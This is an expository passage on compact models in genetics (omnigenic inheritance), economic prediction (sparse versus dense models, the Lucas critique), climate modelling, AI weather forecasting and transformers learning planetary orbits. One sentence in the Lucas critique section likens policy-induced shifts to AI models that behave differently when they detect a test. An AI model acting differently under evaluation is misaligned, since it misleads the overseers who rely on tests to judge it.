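Suppose a disease has 100 core genes, which affect it directly, and 10,000 peripheral genes, which affect it only indirectly. Suppose also that variants in a typical core gene contribute ten times as much variance as those in a peripheral gene. If each peripheral gene contributes one unit, the core genes contribute 1,000 units in total and the peripheral genes 10,000, so about 91% of the genetic variance comes from the peripheral genes.

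Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019), in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*, turned the idea into a formal model. In its simplest form, a peripheral variant's effect on the trait is

$$\beta_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,\gamma_j$$

where a is the variant's effect on the activity of core gene j, and γ is that gene's effect on the trait. With 10,000 variants and ten core genes there are 100,000 values of a, but only ten of γ. Anyone who knew the activity of the ten core genes could ignore the peripheral variants. Boyle and colleagues suggest using this as a formal definition of core genes. It would also make them a good coarse-graining, since ten variables would replace thousands.

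Naomi Wray and colleagues argued in 2018 that common diseases are more complex than a model built around core genes implies. *Implementing Core Genes and an Omnigenic Model for Behaviour Traits Prediction* reports similar criticisms, including that geneticists should not look only for core genes. Boyle and colleagues concede that the distinction between core genes and other genes may be a matter of degree and that some diseases may have no core genes, which makes the general idea hard to refute.

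Its most extreme version is easier to test, because it predicts that essentially every regulatory variant active in the relevant tissue affects the trait. Boyle and colleagues estimated that more than 100,000 variants affect height and that most stretches of 100,000 DNA letters contain at least one. But Yengo and colleagues found that the regions around their 12,111 SNPs, which cover about 21% of the genome, account for nearly all the heritability due to common variants in people of European ancestry. Regions around randomly chosen SNPs with similar properties accounted for only 27% of it. Very small effects could still exist elsewhere, but the variants that matter seem to be more concentrated than the extreme version suggests. One possible reason, given in *The interaction of biological network topology and mutation effects*, is that gene networks are divided into modules that limit how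 far a gene's effects spread.

### From many variants to a few pathways

Even if thousands of variants affect a trait, they may act through a few pathways that could be described briefly. The evidence for this is fairly good. Yengo and colleagues compared studies of height ranging from about 130,000 people to 5.3 million. The number of associated SNPs rose from 240 to 12,111, but the same broad groups of related genes stood out at every sample size. The SNPs also clustered near genes in which mutations cause disorders of skeletal growth. Geneticists therefore had a rough list of the relevant biology long before they had found most of the variants. They often still don't know which gene a variant acts on, or how, so the list is not yet a mechanism.

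Pathways are easier to identify for simpler traits. In *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* (2021), Sinnott-Armstrong, Naqvi and colleagues studied the levels of three substances in the blood of about 300,000 people. One was urate, a waste product that can crystallise in the joints and cause gout. Six of the ten strongest genetic signals for urate were close to genes for the transporters that move it between blood and urine in the kidneys. Biologists already knew that the kidneys control urate levels, so the statistics pointed to the right mechanism, although earlier studies of this kind had helped identify some of the transporters.

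Yet the leading pathways explained only about 10% of the heritability due to common variants, excluding one variant with an unusually large effect on urate. The rest came from roughly 10,000 background variants for each substance. This fits the omnigenic model, but Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues did not test whether the background variants act through the core genes.

Iakovliev, McGurnaghan and colleagues tested this more directly in *Genome-wide aggregated trans-effects on risk of type 1 diabetes* (2023). In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin. The group used earlier data on gene activity in blood to build scores that predict the activity of about 4,100 genes from variants far from each gene in the genome. They compared the scores of 4,964 people with the disease and 7,497 without it. One variant can affect both the disease and an unrelated gene, so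 they looked mainly for genes whose scores combined several separate variants. A gene is more likely to be a cause if many variants that raise its activity also raise the risk of disease.

The group identified nine likely core genes. Seven of them affect regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune system, so many small effects seem to converge on one process. Three of the nine also cause rare inherited forms of diabetes, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the group used a more lenient standard for genes already known to cause such forms, and two of the three met only that standard. The number nine also depends on where the group set its thresholds, since 309 scores had a strong association with the disease. *Transcripts with high distal heritability mediate genetic effects on complex metabolic traits* reports a similar pattern, in which nearby variants have little effect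 on the genes that drive a trait, but distant ones influence them extensively.

A pathway that explains 10% of the variation between people may still explain most of how a trait works. If everyone had identical urate transporters, the transporter genes would explain none of the variation in urate, but the kidneys would still depend on the transporters. Similarly, common variants in a gene may have tiny effects even when a drug that blocks its protein has a large one. Geneticists may be able to explain how bones grow with far fewer variants than the thousands they need to predict height.

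### Six economic datasets

Economists often have almost as many possible predictors as observations. An ordinary regression then fits the noise and forecasts badly. One remedy is a sparse model, which keeps a few predictors and drops the rest. Another is a dense model, which keeps them all but shrinks their weights towards zero. *Economic Predictions with Big Data* (Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri, 2021) compared the two on six well-known datasets, using a method that can produce either.

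Their method gives each predictor i a weight β that follows this rule:

$$\beta_i \sim \begin{cases} N(0,\ \sigma^2\gamma^2) & \text{with probability } q \\ 0 & \text{with probability } 1-q \end{cases}$$

Each weight is either exactly zero or a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero. The probability q controls how many predictors the model includes, γ controls how large their weights tend to be, and σ is the typical size of the prediction errors. A small q with a large γ gives a sparse model, and a large q with a small γ gives a dense one. Giannone and colleagues started with a prior, the probabilities they assigned before looking at the data, that treated every q from 0 to 1 as equally likely. They then updated these probabilities using the data.

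| What the model predicts | Possible predictors | Observations | Share of predictors favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly growth of US industrial output | 130 | 659 | About 23% |
| Economic growth of countries, 1960–85 | 60 | 90 | Nearly all |
| Return on US shares over Treasury bills | 16 | 68 | Unclear, slightly favours all |
| Returns on individual US shares | 144 | About 1.4 million | Intermediate |
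| Murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 | Very few |
| US court rulings on taking private property | 138 | 312 | Nearly all |

Only the murder data clearly favoured a sparse model. Even where a moderate number of predictors worked best, the data didn't show which ones to include. For industrial output, the best models had about 30 predictors, but many different sets of 30 did about equally well.

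Giannone and colleagues also tested forecasts on data they had not used for fitting. For industrial output, they fitted the models to data from the 1960s and forecast 1970, then added that year to the data and forecast 1971, and so on for 45 years. Across the six datasets, an average over many models usually beat any single sparse model. Similarly, in the DREAM5 contest, pooling the teams' lists of gene links worked more reliably than choosing one.

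They concluded that sparsity in economic data is often an illusion, produced by methods that assume it. Their simulations support the claim about methods. When all 100 predictors in a simulated dataset mattered, the lasso, a popular method that sets many weights to exactly zero, vastly underestimated how many did. Their own method usually estimated the number well, but it tended to find too few when the predictors together explained very little.

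### How the answer depends on the prior

Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, replied that the method favours dense models. Giving a predictor a tiny weight produces almost the same forecasts as giving it a weight of zero, so it is hard to tell from the data which weight is right. The method may therefore include many predictors that barely affect the forecasts.

To test this, Fava and Lopes added two columns of random numbers to each of five of the datasets. The method mostly excluded them from the murder data, where their inclusion probabilities were 2% and 4%. But the probabilities were 56% and 55% for economic growth, and 71% and 48% for the return on shares. Every predictor starts at 50% because the prior treats all values of q as equally likely, so a probability near 50% is very weak evidence that a predictor matters. They used only one set of random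 numbers, and the exact figures would vary with another.

Fava and Lopes then replaced the bell curve with a distribution that makes large weights more plausible. In the data on court rulings, the number of predictors with a probability above 50% fell from 106 to 30. For industrial output, only 7 of the 130 remained above 50%, few enough for an economist to call the model sparse. But it isn't clear that the new prior is better. When they simulated data in which three of 16 predictors mattered, the new prior produced fewer false positives at moderate noise levels but was also more likely to miss a real predictor.

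They agree with Giannone and colleagues that economists should not assume sparsity without evidence. Their experiments also don't undermine the finding that averages over many models forecast better. The remaining dispute is about how many weights are exactly zero, and these datasets seem too small to settle it. A more useful question is how many predictors a model needs to reach a given accuracy. The answer may also differ between parts of one model, so *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs* (2022) estimates a separate probability of inclusion for each group of terms.

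### Sparse predictions and sparse causes

A sparse model can predict well even when many causes matter, because economic statistics tend to rise and fall together. Suppose an outcome y is the sum of ten predictors, each with a variance of 1, and every pair of predictors has a correlation r. The share of the variation in y that a single predictor explains is

$$R^2 = \frac{1+9r}{10}$$

When ten causes matter equally and are independent, each explains 10% of the variance. If the correlation between them is 0.9, any one explains 91% and any two explain about 96%. A method that looks for short models would probably stop at one or two, even though the others matter just as much. Its choice would depend on chance and might well change with next year's data.

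The chosen predictor's weight would also greatly overstate its effect. In this example, the model with one predictor gives it a weight of 9.1, because the weight also reflects the effects of the other nine. If a government raised that predictor by one unit and left the others alone, y would rise by 1, not 9.1. The model would also imply that changing any of the other nine has no effect on y.

In the murder data, for example, the method chose the square of income per person more often than any other predictor, 65% of the time. The 284 predictors include many transformations and combinations of a few original statistics, and this one happened to summarise the useful information well. That does not make it the main cause of murder. Giannone and colleagues warn that in most cases economists should not read the terms in such predictive models as causes.

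Conversely, the method may favour a dense model even when there are only a few real causes. This can happen if the causes are closely correlated with many irrelevant predictors, because a combination of those predictors can stand in for the causes. So the number of terms in a good predictive model is not a count of causes.

The number of terms also depends on the choice of variables. In the example with ten predictors, y is exactly ten times their average, so a model that uses the average needs only one term. Interpretability researchers look for features instead of single neurons for a similar reason. But Giannone and colleagues point out that someone who has seen the data can always construct a variable that makes the model sparse. A short description in new variables is therefore more convincing if researchers chose the variables before seeing the data, or if the description also holds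 for new data.

Geneticists have an advantage over economists because chance decides which of a parent's two copies of a stretch of DNA a child inherits. Yengo and colleagues found that their score explained about a third of the variation in height between siblings. Siblings have the same parents and usually grow up in the same home, so differences between families can't explain this result. The score must reflect real effects of DNA, even though many of its SNPs only mark the stretch of DNA that contains the cause. Economists seldom have this kind of random assignment. They usually have to find a case where one predictor changed while the others stayed the same to learn which of ten correlated predictors matters.

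## Climate simulations and simple climate models

Climate scientists can't rerun the Earth with a different amount of carbon dioxide, so they experiment on models. These range from a single equation to programs that simulate winds, clouds and oceans worldwide. The largest programs are too complex for anyone to understand as a whole, but the single equation explains a surprising amount.

### One equation

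The Earth gains energy from sunlight and loses it by sending infrared radiation into space. If the two amounts differ, it warms or cools until they match. A surface facing the Sun at the Earth's distance receives S = 1,361 watts per square metre. The Earth blocks a disc of sunlight but has four times the area of that disc, so each square metre receives a quarter of this on average. Clouds, ice and other bright surfaces reflect a fraction α, about 0.3. A black object at temperature T radiates σT⁴ per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. So

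$$\frac{S(1-\alpha)}{4} = \sigma T^4$$

The left side is 238 watts per square metre, which gives a temperature of 255 K, or −18 °C. The Earth's surface averages about 15 °C, and the 33-degree difference is the greenhouse effect. Most of the radiation that escapes to space comes from colder air high above the surface.

Extra carbon dioxide reduces the radiation that escapes. Climate scientists call the resulting imbalance the forcing, F. As the planet warms by ΔT, the balance changes by λΔT, where λ is the feedback parameter. Warming stops when the two add up to zero, so

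$$\Delta T = \frac{F}{-\lambda}$$

In *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity* (2021), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that assesses climate research, estimates that doubling carbon dioxide gives a forcing of 3.93 watts per square metre and that the feedback parameter λ is −1.16 watts per square metre per °C. The equilibrium climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from this doubling, is therefore 3.93 / 1.16, or about 3.4 °C. The IPCC's best estimate is a little lower, at 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C, because it also uses evidence from recent warming and ancient climates.

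The feedback parameter is a sum of several effects:

| Effect of one degree of warming | Change in energy balance (watts per square metre) |
|---|---|
| A warmer planet radiates more | −3.22 |
| The air holds more water vapour, and its temperature changes with height | +1.30 |
| Clouds change | +0.42 |
| Snow and ice melt, so the surface reflects less | +0.35 |
| Other effects | −0.01 |
| Total | −1.16 |

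The simple equation gives an approximate value for the first of these. If the radiation that escapes is proportional to the fourth power of the surface temperature, then one degree of warming raises it by 4 × 238 / 288, or 3.3 watts per square metre. The equation can't give the others, and they make a large difference. With the first effect alone, doubling carbon dioxide would cause only 1.2 °C of warming.

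Clouds are the least certain feedback, with an IPCC range of −0.10 to +0.94. If the other effects stay the same, the lower value gives a sensitivity of 2.3 °C and the higher one gives 6.1 °C. The higher sensitivity is much further from 3.4 °C because the sum of the feedbacks is in the denominator, so each step of that sum towards zero adds more warming than the last.

### Clouds and tuning

The energy balance equation also leaves out rainfall, winds and the seasons. It doesn't show how long the warming takes, which depends on how quickly the ocean absorbs heat. Scientists use general circulation models to calculate these things and the feedbacks. These models divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them in short time steps.

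The grid boxes in climate simulations are large. *Uncertainty in predictions of the climate response* (Stainforth, Aina and colleagues, 2005) used a model whose boxes measured about 280 by 420 kilometres at the equator. Smaller boxes need far more computing, and the climate scientist Kate Marvel, quoted by Skeptical Science, points out that no computer can simulate very small and very large scales at once.

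Most clouds would fit many times over into a box of that size, so the model can't simulate them individually. It uses a parameterisation, an approximate formula for the overall effect of processes smaller than a box. One common formula gives the fraction C of a box that clouds cover:

$$C = 1-\sqrt{\frac{1-H}{1-H_c}}$$

H is the average relative humidity of the box, and H_c is the humidity at which clouds begin to form. A box can contain clouds before its average humidity reaches 100% because some parts are more humid than others. If H is 0.9, clouds cover 42% of the box when H_c is 0.7 and 29% when H_c is 0.8.

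Modellers cannot look up the right value of H_c, because it represents how unevenly moisture is spread within a box, which varies from place to place. They therefore tune such numbers within plausible limits until the simulated climate resembles the real one. This is sensible, but it weakens one of the main tests of a model, which is whether it reproduces past temperatures. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, warn that such a match is not always independent of the model's tuning.

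### Held's hierarchy of models

Tuned formulas interact with one another and with the simulated winds, so the people who build a model often can't tell why it behaves as it does. In *The Gap between Simulation and Understanding in Climate Modeling* (2005), Isaac Held, a climate theorist at an American government laboratory, argued that this was becoming a serious problem. Simulations were improving, but theorists kept building their own idealised models. Many were more elaborate than they needed to be, and too few people studied each one for anyone to relate its results properly to those of the others or of the large simulations. Held included his own work in this criticism.

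Held considered whether understanding a whole climate model matters if the aim is only to simulate well. It might not, if scientists could test each component separately and then join them together. They can do this for the code that calculates how radiation passes through clear air, by comparing it with much more detailed calculations and with laboratory measurements. But they had no agreed formula for convection, the rising of warm, moist air that produces storms, so modellers tried ideas based on experience and kept what worked. Held called this "tinkering". Understanding the whole model would make it less random. For example, many models produced a false second band of tropical rain in the eastern Pacific, and a modeller who knew which part of the convection formula made it worse would know where to start correcting it.

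The large models differ in too many ways at once for comparisons between them to provide this understanding. Held proposed a hierarchy of models, in which each level adds one source of complexity to the level below. He described a model of a planet with a uniform surface, simplified radiation, and water vapour that releases heat when it condenses but never forms clouds. Running this model with three convection formulas produced three very different patterns of tropical rain. Because almost everything else was the same, researchers could then investigate which feature of the formulas caused the differences.

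Held envied biologists because they can study bacteria, fruit flies and mice on the way to understanding humans, and because of evolution, much of what they learn from one organism applies to the next. Climate scientists have few other planets with atmospheres to study, and each has its own peculiarities, so they have to build their own simpler cases and persuade colleagues to study the same ones. Held proposed a 1956 model with only two layers of air as climate science's equivalent of the bacterium *E. coli*.

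Simpler systems still take work to understand, as biologists have found with the worm's 302 neurons and with the simulated bacterium. But climate modellers can remove clouds, mountains or oceans from a simulated planet and still have one that works. Biologists can rarely do the same with organs or genes. The hierarchy of models therefore seems a good remedy, but it helps only if a mechanism found in a simpler model still operates when researchers restore the missing complexity, and they have to check this at every step.

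### Four hundred versions of one model

Stainforth and colleagues measured how much the uncertain formulas matter. They chose six numbers that affect clouds and rain, including the humidity threshold, and asked experts for plausible alternative values. Members of the public then ran the model on their home computers with different combinations of these values. Each run covered 45 simulated years, the last 15 with doubled carbon dioxide. After removing unstable runs, the group had 414 versions of the model.

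The sensitivities ranged from 1.9 to 11.5 °C. Most were near 3.4 °C, the standard version's value, but 4.2% exceeded 8 °C. Yet every version matched the present climate about as well as other leading models did, by the group's measure, which combined errors in temperature, pressure, rainfall and two flows of heat from the sea. As with sloppy models, very different settings fitted the available data but gave different results once the experimenters changed the conditions.

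The effects of the six numbers were not additive either. When Stainforth and colleagues predicted each combination's feedback by adding the effects of its separate changes, they systematically underestimated the sensitivity, and more than a fifth of the predictions missed by over two standard errors. The rate at which rising columns of air mix with the air around them mattered especially. Without the model versions that altered this rate, no sensitivity exceeded 8 °C.

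RealClimate (2005), a blog by climate scientists, replied that a model can be built to behave in extreme ways without that behaviour being realistic. It called the group's comparison with data very weak and proposed a stronger one based on the last ice age, when larger ice sheets and lower levels of greenhouse gases produced a forcing of about −6.6 watts per square metre and the Earth was about 5.5 °C colder. That is about 0.8 °C for each watt per square metre, which implies about 3 °C of warming for doubled carbon dioxide, give or take 1 °C.

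This seems a good argument against the highest values, and it needs only the one-line equation and some evidence about the past. It assumes that feedbacks in an ice age resemble those in a warmer world, which may be only roughly true. Stainforth and colleagues said they could not assign probabilities to their results, including 11 °C, because the range depended on which numbers they had chosen to vary.

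### Fifty years of projections

Old climate projections can be tested against temperatures recorded after they were published, which modellers could not have tuned their models to match. Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with observations from each projection's publication until 2017 or until the projection ended. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, four projected too much, and three projected too little.

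A projection can fail because its physics is wrong or because its author guessed wrongly how much carbon dioxide people would emit. To separate these, the group also calculated the warming per unit of forcing, in the projection and in reality:

$$\text{implied response} = F_{2\times}\,\frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}$$

Here F₂ₓ is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with observations. Two scenarios in a well-known 1988 set by James Hansen and others projected too much warming, mainly because their assumed forcing was too high.

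Many of these projections came from energy balance models little more complicated than the equation above. RealClimate (2019) concluded that the success of both simple and complex models should increase confidence that current models are right for mostly the right reasons. However, most of the early energy balance models took their sensitivity from a larger model, because it can't be derived from the equation, so the two kinds of model are not independent.

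Some of the early projections were also right partly by luck. Several from the 1970s overestimated the warming per unit of forcing because they ignored the time the ocean takes to warm up, and underestimated the forcing because they ignored every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide. The two errors roughly cancelled, so the projected temperatures were close to the real ones. Hausfather and colleagues could detect this only because they examined warming and forcing separately. Their standard was also fairly lenient, since it counted a projection as consistent with observations unless the difference was statistically significant. Even so, 14 consistent projections out of 17 over several decades is a strong record for global temperature.

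### Why the average is easier than the regions

One equation can do so well, even though nobody can summarise the simulations, because the energy that winds and currents carry from one place to another cancels out when we add up the whole planet.

Suppose the Earth has two halves, each with a forcing of 3.93 and a feedback of −1.16. Each warms by 3.4 °C. Now suppose the warming changes the winds so that they carry an extra 1 watt per square metre out of one half and into the other. The first half warms by 2.93 / 1.16, or 2.5 °C, and the second by 4.93 / 1.16, or 4.3 °C. The average is still 3.4 °C. We need to know about the winds to calculate the warming of either half but not the average, so in coarse-graining terms only the global average has its own short rule.

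In reality, the cancellation is imperfect because feedbacks differ between regions, so the pattern of warming also has some effect on the average. But the example fits what Stainforth and colleagues saw. Their low-sensitivity and high-sensitivity versions had broadly similar maps of warming, with more warming at high latitudes, and the pattern was stronger in versions with higher sensitivity. Rainfall varied more between versions. One low-sensitivity version became much drier east of the Mediterranean, while the standard version and a high-sensitivity one did not. Versions with similar sensitivities often differed in such details too.

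So a compact account may exist for an aggregate quantity but not for the regional details. The equation provides much of what is needed to decide how quickly the world should cut emissions, but planning a reservoir in Syria requires rainfall projections, which have to come from simulations that disagree.

### Hot models and related models

In CMIP6, the latest completed round of an international comparison of climate models, climate sensitivities ranged from about 1.8 to 5.6 °C. The top of this range is above the 2 to 5 °C that the IPCC considers very likely, and many of the models with the highest sensitivities also simulate too much warming in recent decades. Much of the increase in sensitivity since the previous round came from clouds outside the tropics. Modellers had changed how they represent these clouds to agree better with satellite observations, and in some models this made the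 projections of future warming less plausible.

The IPCC combined climate model results with observed warming and emulators to project global temperature, rather than using the plain average of the models. Emulators are small energy balance models, calibrated here to the IPCC's own estimate of climate sensitivity, and they served as a check on the more complicated models.

Emergent constraints are another way to narrow the range. If models with less low cloud over tropical oceans today also tend to warm more, scientists can measure the real cloud and use that relationship to estimate sensitivity. But models produce a huge number of measurable quantities, so some will correlate with sensitivity by chance, as some SNPs do with a trait. A new generation of models gives an out-of-sample test, and many constraints that looked strong in the previous generation were weaker in CMIP6. A constraint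 is more believable if physicists can explain why the two quantities should be related, but an explanation is easy to invent after seeing the correlation.

Agreement among models is also weaker evidence than their number suggests. Modelling groups share code, formulas and observations, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. If each of n models has an error of typical size σ, and any two errors have a correlation r, the typical error of their average is

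$$\sigma\sqrt{r+\frac{1-r}{n}}$$

If each model's error has standard deviation σ and the errors are independent, the average of 30 models has an error of 0.18σ. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average has an error of 0.72σ, about the same as the average of two independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation would hardly help, because the error can't fall below 0.71σ. Similarly, most of Stainforth's model versions had climate sensitivities near 3.4 °C, but this is poor evidence that the true sensitivity is 3.4 °C because all of them were variants of one model.

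### Weather models that learn from data

Computer scientists have recently shown that neural networks can forecast the weather accurately without being given the equations of physics. They train a network on decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, then feed each prediction back in to forecast further ahead. Most of these networks learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, so they depend indirectly on physics. Once trained, they run tens of thousands of times faster than conventional models.

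*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the best AI forecasting models, Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones. Its five-day forecasts of a cyclone's position were off by 230 kilometres on average in 2023 and 2024, compared with 370 for the leading European physics-based system. It also predicted wind strength better than a specialised American model with much finer resolution. The network used a grid of about 28 kilometres and had also learned from records of nearly 5,000 real cyclones. Forecasters had thought they needed a finer grid because a storm's strength depends on small-scale processes near its centre. The coarse data evidently contained more information about intensity than people had recognised, though nobody has expressed that information as a formula.

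Networks without such records are less accurate on intensity. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested several on storms from 2025. The best, FGN, predicted positions better than the European system for about 90% of 41 storms, but tended to underestimate the strongest winds.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared a physics-based model with several slightly older neural networks. Most of the networks were better on ordinary days, but the physics-based model was better at almost every lead time on heat, cold and wind that broke the records in the networks' training data. The networks' errors grew steadily with the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts were loosely capped. The networks also tended to fail on the same events, perhaps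 because they had learned from the same data, so agreement between them would have been falsely reassuring.

### Removing the strongest storms

A network might forecast strong storms by learning how storms work or by memorizing similar ones. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, distinguished between the two by removing strong storms from the training data. They deleted every moment when a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above was active anywhere, which was a quarter of the data, and trained the network FourCastNet from scratch on the rest. As a control, they trained other copies after deleting a random quarter that contained no such storms. They tested all the networks on 20 storms of Category 5, the strongest class.

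The control copies forecast the storms fairly well. The copies trained without strong cyclones predicted much weaker storms, with central pressures barely below 980 hectopascals, whereas the real storms fell below 970. When the forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in their training data, these copies predicted that it would weaken. They scored about the same as the other copies on global weather and weaker cyclones, so those scores alone would not have revealed the failure.

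Sun and colleagues also trained versions of the model on data with strong tropical cyclones removed from just one ocean. These versions could forecast Category 5 storms there with some success, so they had applied what they learned from other oceans. Training on strong winter storms outside the tropics, which can have equally low pressure, did not help, probably because those storms work differently.

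The same group reached a similar conclusion about a real event in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026). In April 2024, about 60 millimetres of rain fell around Dubai in 12 hours, almost twice the highest amount for that area in the training data. Two networks predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. But similar storms had brought as much rain elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, and the group found no sign that the networks had extrapolated from weaker rain near Dubai. The group did not retrain these networks from scratch, so this evidence is less direct than that from the cyclone experiment.

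The networks reproduce some physical relationships, though not all. In FourCastNet's forecasts, winds near the centre of a cyclone did not properly balance the pressure. But copies trained with strong storms had this fault too, so it can't explain why only the copies trained without them failed. Chalumeau and colleagues found that newer networks largely reproduce the way wind strength and pressure vary together, apart from their bias in intensity. These networks may have learned a relationship that holds for the kinds of storm in their training data without learning the physics behind it.

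This limitation matters more for climate than for weather, because a warmer world will produce conditions that are not in the historical record. Researchers are building fast networks that imitate climate models over many years, partly to estimate how often rare disasters will occur. Sun and colleagues doubt that such networks can describe storms stronger than any in their training data, and suggest adding strong storms from physics-based models to that data. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, offer another possible source of strong storms. They searched for small changes to Hurricane Fiona's starting conditions that would turn it towards the American coast, and produced a storm with lower pressure than Hurricane Sandy.

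### Planetary orbits

The orbit experiment that Zador described is useful because we can write down exactly what a network ought to have learned about planets, which nobody can do for weather. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a transformer predicted the next position with an R² above 0.9999 on new solar systems, but its later answers about forces were nonsense.

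Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The group used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that the network's answers followed, and it returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. The same procedure found Newton's law every time for a model that received the true masses, positions and speeds.

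The strange formulas are probably not laws that the network uses, because the program returns a formula even when the answers follow no simple rule. But the comparison shows that the network had not represented orbits in a way that made forces easy to learn.

In the same study, Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, then asked them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained mistakes, but their legal moves frequently matched those on the real board. The networks seem to have kept the details they needed to predict moves and lost others, which is a kind of coarse-graining. Coarse-graining works well except for questions that depend on the lost details.

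Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with orbits to the experiment's design. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network a separate symbol for each, so it had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it could not work out distances. Liu's group used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

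They then varied how many past positions the network could see. When it saw 100, they could read the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit from its activations almost perfectly, and the force less well. When it saw only two, the reverse was true. Two positions are enough to apply Newton's laws because they give the planet's position and velocity. Similar networks could therefore arrive at something like Kepler's description, which fits an ellipse to the whole path, or something like Newton's, which works from the forces at each moment.

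This is a good reason not to treat Vafa's result as a general limit on transformers. However, the fact that a quantity can be read from a network's activations doesn't prove that the network uses it, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether their networks could apply forces to a new problem. The network that encoded forces better also made worse long-range predictions, because its small errors grew from step to step, while the other network averaged them out by fitting an ellipse to 100 points. Choosing between the two by accuracy would therefore have favored the less Newtonian network. Liu's group could tell them apart because they already knew both the force and ellipse descriptions and could look for each.

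## Economic forecasts, policy changes and field trials

Households and firms often change their plans in advance when they expect higher prices or a new tax, whereas planets follow the same law of gravity whatever astronomers predict. A relationship that economists measure under one policy may therefore disappear when a government adopts another.

### The Lucas critique

In the 1960s many economists relied on the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. Their statistical models implied that a government could permanently raise output and employment by accepting more inflation. Lucas used a simple model in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) to explain why this policy could fail.

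In the model, sellers see the price of their own product but not the general level of prices. If a seller's price is higher than expected, customers may want more of that product, which makes it worth producing more. Or all prices may have risen, which doesn't. Sellers assume it is partly each, so they produce somewhat more. Adding up all the sellers gives

$$y = \theta\beta\,(\pi - \pi^e)$$

Here y is the percentage by which output exceeds its trend, π is inflation, and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. β measures how strongly sellers respond when their own product really becomes more valuable, and θ is the share of an unexpected price change that they attribute to their own product.

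Suppose θβ is 0.5 and people are used to 2% inflation. An economist who plots several years of data will find the line y = 0.5π − 1, on which each extra point of inflation goes with half a percent more output. The government sees the line and raises inflation to 6%.

| Situation | Inflation | Expected inflation | Output predicted by the line | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year, old policy | 2% | 2% | On trend | On trend |
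| Surprise year, old policy | 4% | 2% | 1% above | 1% above |
| First year of new policy | 6% | 2% | 2% above | 2% above |
| Later years of new policy | 6% | 6% | 2% above | On trend |
| First year back at the old rate | 2% | 6% | On trend | 2% below |

The line fitted the old data perfectly and forecast the first year of the new policy. It failed once people expected 6% inflation, because only unexpected inflation raises output.

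The slope can also change. In Lucas's model, θ = τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general price level and σ² is the variance of surprises in the general price level. If the two variances are equal, θ is a half. If erratic policy then triples σ², θ falls to a quarter and the slope halves, because sellers learn that a surprisingly high price is usually due to inflation.

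Economists call the fitted line a reduced-form model. Like the predictive models that Giannone and colleagues compared, it summarises how outcomes moved together under the policies of the time. A structural model includes people's goals and expectations, and its parameters are supposed to stay the same when policy changes. In this example, β is such a parameter, and Lucas expected it to be fairly stable because it depends on things like how easily producers can store their goods. Better storage could still change β, so a model is structural only with respect to certain kinds of change.

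Lucas accepted that the large statistical models of his day forecast well a few quarters ahead. Forecasters adjusted the constant in an equation whenever its recent errors ran in one direction, which let them follow changes in behaviour without explaining them. But he argued that this success was no evidence that the models could predict the effects of a new policy.

Economists before Lucas had estimated how much an investment tax credit would raise investment, assuming that firms thought it was permanent. If firms instead expect the credit to be unavailable for about five years and then available for one, they will hurry to invest while they can get it. Lucas calculated that introducing the credit would then raise investment by about 4.5 times as much as in the earlier estimates, or somewhat less if firms take time to adjust.

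It is less clear how much the critique explains about the 1970s, when inflation and unemployment were both high. Lucas pointed out that fitted Phillips curves had roughly forecast the start of the inflation but not the later shift in the curve. Keynesian economists tested whether policy changes had altered people's behaviour and mostly blamed other causes. The logic of the critique seems right, but economists have to check case by case how much a relationship shifts. The same logic applies to AI models that behave differently when they detect a test.

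### Adding up rational people

Structural models start from individual goals, but in the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that assuming each person pursues their goals rationally tells economists little about how total demand responds to prices.

Their theorem concerns excess demand, the amount of each good that people want at given prices minus the amount they already own. Prices are in equilibrium when excess demand is zero for every good. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains that if everyone has consistent preferences and buys the best bundle they can afford, total excess demand must meet three conditions. It changes continuously with prices. Its value, summed across all goods, is zero because people pay for what they buy with what they sell. It depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price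 doesn't affect it.

According to the theorem, there are no other conditions. Any pattern of demand that meets these three could come from some group of rational people, except perhaps at prices very close to zero.

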